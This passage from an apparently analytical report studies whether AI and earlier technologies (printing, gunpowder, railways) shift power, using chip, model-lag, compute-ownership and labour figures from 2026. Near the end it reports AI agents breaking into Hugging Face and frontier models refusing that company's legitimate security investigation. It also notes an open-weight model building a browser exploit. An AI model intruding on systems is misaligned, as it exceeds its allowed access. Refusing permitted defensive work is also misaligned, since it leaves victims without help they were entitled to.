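The two columns differ a lot, and the larger estimates are fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60% of cities near Mainz had a press, compared with 40% of those further away, and 45% of the near cities became Protestant, compared with 35% of the others. Dividing the 10-point difference in religion by the 20-point difference in printing implies that a press raised a city's chance of converting by 50 percentage points. But if being near Mainz added four points for some other reason, such as trade routes, printing would explain only six of the ten points, and the estimate would fall to 30.

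Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops or governed themselves before printing, which makes such a hidden cause less likely. The published version of *Printing and Protestants* (2014) puts the effect in 1600 at 29 points or more, but another estimation method gave no clear effect for that year. Nearly all the religious variation in the data comes from the Holy Roman Empire, which covered Germany and its neighbours. In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall question whether the German pattern held elsewhere.

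Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, found that cities with more competitive printing before 1517 produced more Protestant material, which was associated with changes in city institutions, such as new laws on public schools and poor relief. To test whether competition had a causal effect, they used the deaths of printers, which changed the number of competitors for reasons unrelated to a city's religion. They report in their summary for LSE Business Review that one more printing firm lowered local book prices by 25%.

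The history of printing suggests that a technology redistributes more power when many firms sell it. But books were very expensive to move between cities, so a city with a single printer had few alternatives. People can use an AI model from almost anywhere, so the number of suppliers in any one place matters much less.

### Who gained from the Reformation

Princes made the largest measured gains from the Reformation. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) tracked 3,094 monasteries in the German lands. Before 1517, the number of monasteries near a town followed similar trends in territories that later became Protestant and in those that remained Catholic. By 1600, it had fallen by more than two-thirds around Protestant towns and by much less around Catholic ones. The paper found evidence that the secular ruler had taken Church wealth in 16 of 18 Protestant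 territories. In Hesse, the ruler took 40% of monastic wealth, and by 1565 monastery lands supplied a seventh of state revenue.

Protestant theologians had wanted to spend this money on pastors, schools and the poor. But they conceded more and more of it to the princes, whose protection they needed. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly worked in government administration, and builders turned from churches to palaces and offices.

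The Reformation therefore shifted power from the Church to existing rulers. This redistributed power between church and state, but it was closer to entrenchment between princes and their subjects. The main limitation for a study of technology is that Cantoni and colleagues measured the effects of religious competition, so the printing press explains their findings only to the extent that it caused the Reformation.

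Before the Reformation, the Church welcomed printing and ordered printed liturgical books, propaganda and indulgences (the certificates of pardon whose sale Luther attacked). An incumbent's enthusiasm for a technology, including AI, is therefore weak evidence that the technology will keep the incumbent in power.

### Gunpowder and the growth of states

Cannon could destroy a medieval wall in hours, even one that had once withstood a year's siege. European rulers responded by building much more expensive fortresses, and later by keeping permanent armies that trained in peacetime. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) asked whether these changes made money more important in war. They compared the tax revenue of each side in 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800.

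Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger advantage in revenue didn't help. After 1650 it won more often, and with a large enough advantage it was up to three times as likely to win as its opponent. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of victory from about 54% to 63%.

The rising cost of war separated states that could raise taxes from those that couldn't. Gennaioli and Voth classed states as cohesive or divided by their size, their ethnic mix and the number of separate states that had existed on their territory in 1300. After 1650, a divided state had a 33% chance of collecting less tax, relative to wages, than it had in the previous half-century, compared with 12.5% for a cohesive state. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to a twentieth in 1780, and its neighbours then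 partitioned the country. Between 1550 and 1780, Spain's forces shrank from 163,000 soldiers and sailors to 126,000, while Austria's grew from 9,000 to 253,000.

Power also shifted within countries, from nobles and towns to central governments. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) argues that small polities couldn't afford the new defences on their own. Merging into a larger state often worked better than forming an alliance, because inland cities in an alliance could leave border cities to pay.

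The evidence that money became more important is weaker than the pattern suggests. The main statistical comparison includes only 38 battles from before 1650, so the early estimate is imprecise, and the difference between the two periods could be partly due to chance. Gennaioli and Voth also say they are checking whether the data fit their theory, and do not claim to have identified cause and effect.

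### Railways and the need for soldiers

Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the surrounding land, so an army of millions would soon have starved. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studies the armed forces of 13 great powers in wars between 1600 and 2000. It compares each country's forces before and after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, and before and after 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical.

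After 1859, armed forces at war were on average about two million people larger than before. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. In a country of 30 million, that is a rise from 480,000 to about 1.1 million people. After 1970 the share fell by two points, almost to its earlier level. The data show no comparable jump after the French Revolution of 1789, although many scholars credit it with creating the mass army.

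Dates alone are weak evidence, because the years after 1859 also brought industrial weapons, faster population growth and two world wars. The researchers therefore also compared countries by railway length. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with roughly 32,000 to 44,000 more people in the armed forces, depending on which other factors they included. Governments that wanted large armies might have built more track, but the researchers cite evidence that governments expecting war usually took control of existing railways instead. They have no similar evidence for cruise missiles, and there have been few great-power wars since 1970.

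These findings bear on Carvalho's argument that citizens have power because elites need them as soldiers. The mass wars of the twentieth century coincided with higher taxes on the rich and a sharp fall in top incomes. Railways probably strengthened ordinary people's bargaining position if they made governments need millions of soldiers, and precision weapons may have weakened it again. But legal rights lasted longer than the need for soldiers. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both kept universal suffrage. Losing one source of de facto power is therefore not enough to undo democracy, at least within 50 years and while governments still need people as workers and taxpayers.

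### Industrial revolutions and the rank of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's economic rise depends most on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy. This spread, he argues, depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. Ding disputes the common account that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

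Suppose one country has the famous companies in a new industry that makes up 3% of its economy. If productivity in that industry doubles, the country's total output rises by about 3%. Another country has no such industry but uses the technology to raise productivity by 10% in sectors that make up 60% of its economy. Its output rises by 6%, twice as much as the first country's.

Ding compares three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first by spreading iron machinery across many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by applying machine tools widely. From the 1960s Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and some types of chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It never did, and Ding attributes this partly to the wider use of computers in the United States.

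The order of the great powers changed in one of these cases and survived a serious challenge in another. Ding's comparison can't give a single effect size, and with three cases it is hard to rule out other causes. For example, the United States also had a fast-growing population and enormous natural resources. If he is right, though, export controls that protect a lead in frontier models may do less for American power than hospitals, factories and schools that learn to use AI well.

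### Families that kept or regained their status

The best evidence of persistence comes from studies of families after political upheavals, after losses of wealth, or simply over time. None of these studies isolates the effect of a technology.

Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti, in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2021), compared tax records from Florence in 1427 and 2011. They couldn't trace family trees, so they matched people by surname and tested whether people who share a surname with the rich of 1427 are still rich. They estimated an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, so a surname with twice the earnings of another in 1427 has about 3% higher earnings today. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the 1427 distribution is associated with about 5% higher earnings today.

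That advantage is small, but it is surprising that any remains. If children inherited half of their parents' relative advantage, about a millionth would be left after 20 generations. An elasticity of 0.04 would require each generation to pass on about 85%. Some of the persistence may come from the method, because unrelated people can share a surname, and families that left Florence or died out are missing from the modern records. Over those six centuries, the top families lost most of their advantage but kept some of it through printing, industrialisation and several changes of regime.

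After 1949, China's Communist government took land from the rural elite, and during the Cultural Revolution it disrupted schooling for everyone. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alberto Alesina and colleagues, 2020) uses archival records and modern surveys to compare the descendants of elite and other households. The revolutions made people more equal for a time, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. The paper points to skills and values that parents passed on, and to family networks that survived, as explanations.

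These surveys include no grandchildren of people who were killed or fled abroad, so the results describe only the families that stayed and survived. Higher income is also not the same as political power. The old landlords' grandchildren regained their families' economic advantage, but the Communist Party still rules the country it took from their grandparents' class.

The end of slavery in the United States destroyed a large part of the wealth of the white southern elite. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson followed these families through the census in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021). They compared households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. For example, if two families were each worth $50,000, one might have held $40,000 in slaves and the other $10,000, so emancipation would have cost the first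 family four times as much.

The larger slaveholders were much poorer by 1870, but their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Marriage and connections with other elite families seem to have helped more than inherited skills. Later censuses didn't record wealth, so the authors had to infer the descendants' position from information such as occupation. They also compared white families with one another. Their result is compatible with a great change for the four million people who were freed, and with white southern elites later regaining much of their political control.

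An AI company could similarly collapse while its founders and investors kept their money, skills and contacts and used them to build another. A regulator that tracked only companies would treat the new one as a newcomer, even though the same people might be in charge.

### When a new technology favours newcomers

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who gains from a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. High costs favour states that are already rich, while the need to reorganise favours newcomers, because old and successful organisations have more habits to change and more senior people whose careers depend on the old methods.

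| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **High cost** | Rich incumbents extend their lead (nuclear weapons) | Few can follow, so whoever succeeds keeps a long lead (aircraft carriers) |
| **Low cost** | The innovation spreads quickly and the advantage fades | Newcomers gain (suicide bombing) |

Britain's navy, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise themselves around it. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet established groups such as the Provisional IRA didn't adopt it, while many younger groups did. Horowitz tests the theory on only a few innovations, and judging how much reorganisation each requires is partly subjective.

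AI's place in the table depends on whether an organisation wants to build it or use it. Training a frontier model is expensive, which favours rich companies and states. Even newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic needed money from backers. Using a model is cheap by comparison, and the difficulty is changing how people work. A new law firm could design every job around AI from the start, while an old one would have to persuade its partners to give up the methods they had succeeded with.

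The cost of a given capability also falls quickly, so an AI system may start in the top row and move to the bottom within a few years. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the American lead in AI with the US monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. He notes that Anthropic itself estimates that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. If this pattern continues, each new capability will first strengthen those who can pay for it and then help organisations that are willing to change. Incumbents could still stay ahead if they always had the next capability, or if a lead of a few months were enough to secure a lasting advantage.

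The theory also fits AI less well than it fits aircraft carriers. Navies had to retrain themselves to use carriers, but AI can do some of the work of reorganising a company, such as rewriting its old software. That would remove part of the newcomers' advantage.

### One plague, two outcomes

The Black Death is the standard example of Acemoglu's point that one shock can have opposite effects in different places. It killed between 30% and 50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. In a district that lost 40% of its workers, each survivor would have had about 67% more land to work, and landlords would have had to compete for labour.

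Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, retell an account from a book by Acemoglu and Robinson of how a small initial difference in institutions between eastern and western Europe became a very large one. In this account, wages rose across the continent. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom there grew stronger, while workers in western Europe kept their gains and feudalism weakened.

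Nagar and Eaves write that western lords did not cap wages, but some of them tried. England's Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered workers to accept the wages they had earned before the plague. The important difference was that western lords couldn't enforce such rules. The comparison is also less rigorous than the studies of cities and families, because the two large regions differed in many ways and eastern serfdom did not reach its full strength until the sixteenth century or later.

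Nagar and Eaves expect AI to magnify differences between countries in a similar way, because it affects many sectors at once, it changes faster than laws do, access to it is very unequal, and governments disagree about what it is. The United States and China have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are still offline. As a general rule, Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge more if AI improves faster and stays more concentrated. Capabilities are now improving quickly, but open-weight models follow within months, so the rule doesn't give a clear forecast.

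Old laws can decide the effects of a new technology. In one small example, a 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. The platforms had a specific law to follow only for the copyright reports. Nobody had designed that law to deal with deepfakes, but it still determined which victims got help.

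The plague is a poor guide to which side AI will favour at first. It made workers scarce, so they gained power until someone stopped them. AI that can do people's jobs has an effect more like the sudden arrival of millions of new workers. Institutions in western Europe only had to let workers keep the advantage the plague had given them, whereas institutions facing AI might have to create one.

### Limits of the precedents

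Scholars study printing and gunpowder because these technologies already had a reputation for changing the world. If researchers examined only the four most famously disruptive of 40 major technologies, and found that all four redistributed power, the true share among the 40 could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Comparing cities with and without a press helps show what printing did, but it can't show how often other technologies have similar effects. Onorato and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they cover four centuries and find that technology both enlarged and shrank armies.

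The effects also took a long time. Luther's protest came 67 years after Gutenberg's press. Cannon spread after 1400, but Gennaioli and Voth find a clear link between money and victory only after 1650. The European Commission's first full review of the AI Act, due by 2029, will come much too early to detect a redistribution of power by AI if it is this slow, but could come too late if change is as fast as Hammond expects.

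As incumbents learn, they can also partly reverse the gains from a technology. The estimated effect of the printing press on religion almost halved between 1530 and 1600, as more cities got presses and the Catholic Church fought back. Hammond describes a quicker example, in which Arab Spring protesters used Facebook to organise against weak governments and China's leaders responded by tightening their control over information.

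The most serious limit is that no earlier technology could replace human thinking across most kinds of work. Printing copied ideas that people had written, and railways carried soldiers who still had to fight. Ferguson uses the horse to show how a long record of safety can end. Britain had about 1.3 million horses in 1811 and 3.3 million in 1911, so for a century industrialisation seemed good for them. Then engines could do nearly everything a horse did, and by 1924 the number had fallen to 1.9 million. The number of horses on American farms fell 92% from its peak to 1974.

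Even if machines have never caused lasting mass unemployment, they still could. An economist in 1900 could have correctly said that new technology had always increased demand for horses, but engines later replaced them. Unlike horses, though, people can own property, vote and organise, so they can use their present power to protect themselves. Ferguson also reports the counterargument that people will keep an advantage as long as a human working with AI does even slightly better than AI alone, but we can't tell from history how long that will be true.

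### The version of the claim that survives

The evidence suggests that transformative technologies can change which organisations and states lead, while many families at the top keep their advantages or recover them within two or three generations. It doesn't support a general law that such technologies overthrow those in power. The direction of any shift in power depends on what the technology costs, how much an organisation must change to use it, and which institutions are in place when it arrives.

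A rule that relies on particular companies or countries staying ahead therefore rests on a less reliable assumption than one that relies on wealthy, well-connected people still having influence. The Church and Spain suggest that even a dominant institution can lose its position, and the German princes show that the winner may be another established power rather than a newcomer. Past technologies would give lawmakers little reason to expect such a change within a few years. Whether lawmakers should be as patient with AI depends on how quickly it is already shifting power, which studies of printing or gunpowder can't measure.

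## Measurements of who holds power over AI now

Researchers count AI chips, test models and survey employers every few months. Most of the resulting figures measure sources of power, such as chips or jobs, and are only weak evidence of who would win a dispute.

### American and Chinese shares of AI chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch relied mainly on customs records, which are suitable because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. This increase has entrenched the United States as the leading country.

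This lead could shrink faster than it appears. The capacity added each quarter is about 2.5 times what it was a year earlier. At that rate, the last twelve months' deliveries make up 60% of all the capacity ever delivered (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). Suppose the American share of new deliveries fell to 50% for one year. The country's share of the total would drop from 72% to about 59%:

0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 50 = 58.8

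Other estimates of the American lead range from 3:1 to 9:1, mostly because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected the number of AI chips in each country at the end of 2025. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives each country's share of the performance of the world's large chip clusters. An unsigned website, *US vs China*, adds up the clusters in an Epoch dataset that covers only 10–20% of the world total. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) estimates total computing capacity.

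| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Chips, end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 |
| Segal | Cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Bogaart and colleagues | Computing capacity delivered since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7.2 |
| *US vs China* | Known clusters in H100 equivalents, March 2025 | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |
| Parrack | Total capacity, October 2026 | – | – | 9 |

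The rows don't form a trend, since weak and strong chips count equally in a chip count. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

Chip smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that much more was smuggled, with restricted Nvidia chips totaling over 1.5 gigawatts.

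A rough conversion shows how much this could matter. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 provided the computing power of about 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would equal about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by then, so a 10% share for China would be 2 million. If that figure left out every smuggled chip, adding them would raise China's share to 17% and cut the American lead from about seven to one to about four to one. This correction is probably too large, because the world's stock has grown since 2025 and Epoch may already count some of these chips.

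Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, the practice that the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule targets. Customs records list those chips under the host country.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed sharply after 2023. According to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in *US vs China*, it fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 points in the index's 2026 edition. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a leading capability index at launch, behind two American systems (Cain 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*).

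Estimates of the lag in months are less reassuring for China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a figure of around seven months. In November 2026 Dan Wang put the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it might reach nine. In *AI*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) thinks it has grown from between three and six months to nine. He attributes this to American action against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). These are informed judgements about a few months of change, so it is too early to say that the long narrowing of the gap has reversed.

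To measure the lag, researchers take the score of the best Chinese model and check when an American model first matched it. If a Chinese model reaches 160 in November and an American one first reached 160 in April, the lag is seven months. If American models have since improved by two points a month, the gap in scores is 14 points. At half a point a month it is 3.5, so a small gap can go with a long lag when progress is slow. The comparison covers only models that companies have released or let others test.

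A country can be far behind in computing capacity and still build a model nearly as good as the leader's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment: a company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many, and each one costs more. Similarly, a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a country's researchers can run and how many customers its models can serve.

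Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute matters more than the American lead of a few months in research. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China spends half a unit on research and an American company matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Those systems could work in offices, laboratories or the armed forces. Parrack also warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or copy the methods behind them.

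The calculation treats each country as a single actor, but American compute belongs to competing companies, while the Chinese government might be able to pool its country's chips. Parrack considers this objection. A tenth of the world's chips at the end of 2025 would have been equivalent to about two million H100s, slightly more than OpenAI used. A project using all of China's chips could therefore have matched the largest American developer, but it would have left none for the rest of the Chinese economy.

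Among states, leads in computing capacity have become more entrenched, while gaps in model quality have narrowed. These figures support export controls that rely on an American lead in chips more than they support a policy that needs American models to stay years ahead.

### Huawei's Horinger data centre

China's best chance of escaping these controls is to make its own chips. Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite images.

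They counted the cooling units on and around each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. One zone of the site had so little cooling that it probably held no powerful AI chips. They found four suitable buildings in the other zones. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some were running. They then used records of Huawei's sales to estimate that three working buildings would have been filled with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100.

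The Huawei Horinger data centre in China has a capacity of about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which lowers the figure to about 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, still under a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity. Horinger is a fair example of China's largest sites, since a broad search found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

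China has plenty of electricity but can't make enough good chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but not catch up, because export controls limit its main ways of expanding.

Even so, Chinese companies already depend less on American chips than they did. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' questions is easier to move to new chips than training, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* therefore treats whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei hardware as a separate question.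 It also examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If Chinese companies could routinely train frontier models this way, export controls could no longer stop them from building such models, though they would still limit how many.

### Leading developers and the companies that own their chips

OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then Anthropic and Google have each overtaken OpenAI at times, though how often depends on the leaderboard. The lead changed at least twice between June and November 2026. Anthropic led briefly in June with Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it by 174 to 169 in November.

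Some of these leads are too small to be certain. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

The amount of compute each company uses is a steadier measure. Epoch AI estimated it for five leading developers in December 2025 from financial filings, analysis of data centres and the companies' disclosures about electrical power.

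| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squared shares add up to a concentration index of about 2,219, equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized companies. Five equal companies would score 2,000, so compute is spread quite evenly within this group. The largest uncertainty is the estimate for DeepMind, but even at the top of its range, about 2.5 million, the index would rise only to about 2,450. These figures are not comparable with the American antitrust threshold of 1,800, because no group of five companies can score below 2,000.

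Entrenchment is clearer in ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. Even if the other four had equal shares, the concentration index for ownership would be at least 1,150, which is as concentrated as if fewer than nine equal-sized owners held all the world's AI compute.

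OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, some of which compete with them. Anthropic, for example, uses part of Colossus 2, which belongs to its rival SpaceXAI. A developer can therefore have the best model and still rely on a competitor to keep it running. The owners also depend on their tenants, because a half-empty data centre loses money. But a tenant whose model needs a million chips has few other places to run it.

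Nvidia has power over most of these owners in turn. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the company earned $65.3 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, a profit margin of 56%. A margin that high suggests buyers have few alternatives, which a high market share alone would not prove. Google is the main exception because its own chips provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents. Broadcom, which makes those chips, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026.

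Open-weight models limit the power of all the leading developers. The best ones are Chinese, so they trail the frontier by about as much as Chinese models do, but they can still do harm. Epoch researchers found that one of them, GLM 5.3, could use a published security fix for Firefox to build a working attack before the fix reached users. It did this against six versions, for about $1,000 each. Cheap access to such abilities shifts power to many small actors, including criminals, while ownership of chips becomes more concentrated.

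### What governments and AI companies need from each other

Segal points out that governments can't build frontier models on their own because the leading companies mainly hold the ability to develop them. The US government put about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The private total is about 33 times as large, though the two figures cover different kinds of spending. Nagar and Eaves add that the technical information governments receive may be months or even years behind the latest developments.

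The Pentagon punished Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk while the military was using the company's Claude model to support operations in Iran, as Segal notes.

AI companies need governments to let them operate. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the clearest case. Parrack writes that the leading companies are also not on course to secure their models against a foreign state and would probably need government help to do it. Political influence can also reach the management of even the most valuable suppliers. In November 2026 Nvidia's board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, ruled out his return, and then reinstated him after 11 days. The board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

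Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that private corporations rather than states increasingly control advanced computing power, frontier models and the direction of research. This is less true of the US government, which has power over companies based in California that governments in Europe and Africa lack. Segal warns that these companies could cut weaker states off from models or data in a dispute over tax or content rules. Chatham House also thinks binding international rules are close to impossible at present, because governments that want growth won't accept the friction and rival powers don't trust each other's military restraint. A government may therefore be able to stop a company at home but be unable to stop AI development elsewhere.

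Nobody regularly measures the balance of power over AI, so any claim about how it is shifting rests on individual cases. Cases from 2026 suggest that the US executive has gained power over American AI companies, and that both have gained power over everyone who depends on the companies' models.

### Workers' bargaining power

Employers' need for workers gives ordinary people much of their de facto power. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios in November 2026, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study points to AI as a possible cause, but the size of the gap also depends on whether the pre-pandemic trend would have continued.

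Young people seem to be in the weakest position. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, although total headcount had not clearly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

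The American and French results are consistent with employers keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. The gap in the white-collar study also came from people employers never hired. If so, established workers would still be hard to replace, and a strike by them would still hurt employers. But people without a job can't strike, and a shortage of openings also weakens employed workers, who have fewer outside offers to use in pay negotiations.

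Employment figures can miss a loss of bargaining power. Suppose a designer's work is worth $100,000 a year to a company. Without the designer, the company could use software and still make $20,000 from the work, and the designer could earn $50,000 elsewhere. Together, the two sides are $30,000 better off with a deal than without one. If they split this gain equally, the salary is $65,000. If better software then lets the company make $40,000 without the designer, the gain from a deal shrinks to $10,000, and an equal split gives a salary of $55,000. The designer loses $10,000 a year, but the employment figures stay the same because the designer still has a job.

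The four studies are therefore consistent with new workers losing some power to employers and most existing workers keeping theirs. They contain no evidence so far that employers can do without the public.

### What compute, scores and revenue leave out

Compute figures depend on how different chips are converted to a common unit. Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents by comparing their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision way of calculating, and cautions that real performance varies with the task. A chip with twice the top speed may not serve twice as many users if it is often idle while data loads from memory. CSIS complains more generally that analysts "measure what is easily quantifiable, not what matters".

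Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, which may differ from what its user can get it to do. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team tried to investigate with the most advanced American models. By Cain's account, the models refused because the work resembled hacking. The team then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and that model did the work. The American models had higher benchmark scores, but their developers had decided what customers could do with them.

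In Hugging Face's case, revenue can understate the influence of freely available models and overstate that of paid ones. Z.ai may have earned nothing from GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, while gaining influence over the tools that a foreign company used in an emergency. A subscription to an American model counts in full, even if the customer could switch to a rival within an afternoon.

The most useful missing measurement is dependence, meaning how much each side would lose, and for how long, if the other stopped cooperating. For example, a tax authority might lose $3 million a day without its AI model and need 90 days to replace it, for a total loss of $270 million. If the supplier would lose $20 million before it found another customer, it is in a much stronger position than the authority, even if it has only a tenth of the market. If the authority kept a tested open-weight model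 in reserve and could switch in five days, its loss would fall to $15 million, and its bargaining position would be slightly stronger than the supplier's.

Governments could collect this information fairly cheaply by asking hospitals, banks and ministries to switch off their main AI model for a day each year and record what stopped working. They could also survey people who used Fable 5 before the June 2026 shutdown about what they did without it. For states, the same measurement is how long Chinese developers could keep up without Nvidia's chips. For workers, it is how long an employer could keep operating through a strike. If that rose from ten days to a hundred, workers would have lost a great deal of power, even if they all still had jobs.

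## Scenarios and estimates of future power

Counts of chips and jobs describe who holds power over AI in 2026. Policymakers use scenarios, probability estimates and simulated crises to judge who might hold it after AGI, and these methods rely on much less data and much more judgement.

A scenario describes how events might unfold. It can alert planners to a possibility they had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that possibility is. A probability estimate gives a number, but often nobody can check it. If a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a thousand days, anyone can count whether it rained on about 200 of them. Humanity will find out only once whether a small group takes control of its future, and neither outcome would prove that an estimate of 20% was wrong. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's data centre is also uncertain, but an inspector could in principle check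 it by counting the chips.

Scenario writers may also fail to imagine the future that arrives. RAND (2025) ran a workshop on backcasting, in which planners start from a future and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. The organisers added historical material because they thought AI might change society so much that participants would have trouble picturing the result.

### RAND's eight scenarios

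*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) contains the best-known set of scenarios about AGI and the ranking of states. Its eight scenarios differ in whether a few actors or many control the development of AGI, and in which countries gain. RAND's newsletter about the report, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), picks out three that show the range.

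| Scenario | Development of AGI | Who gains | Effect on today's ranking of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New '90s | Centralised | The United States | Entrenchment |
| Cold War 2 | Decentralised | Rivals of the United States | Redistribution, or at least a smaller American lead |
| The Corked Bottle | Halted | Nobody gains from AGI | Closest to persistence |

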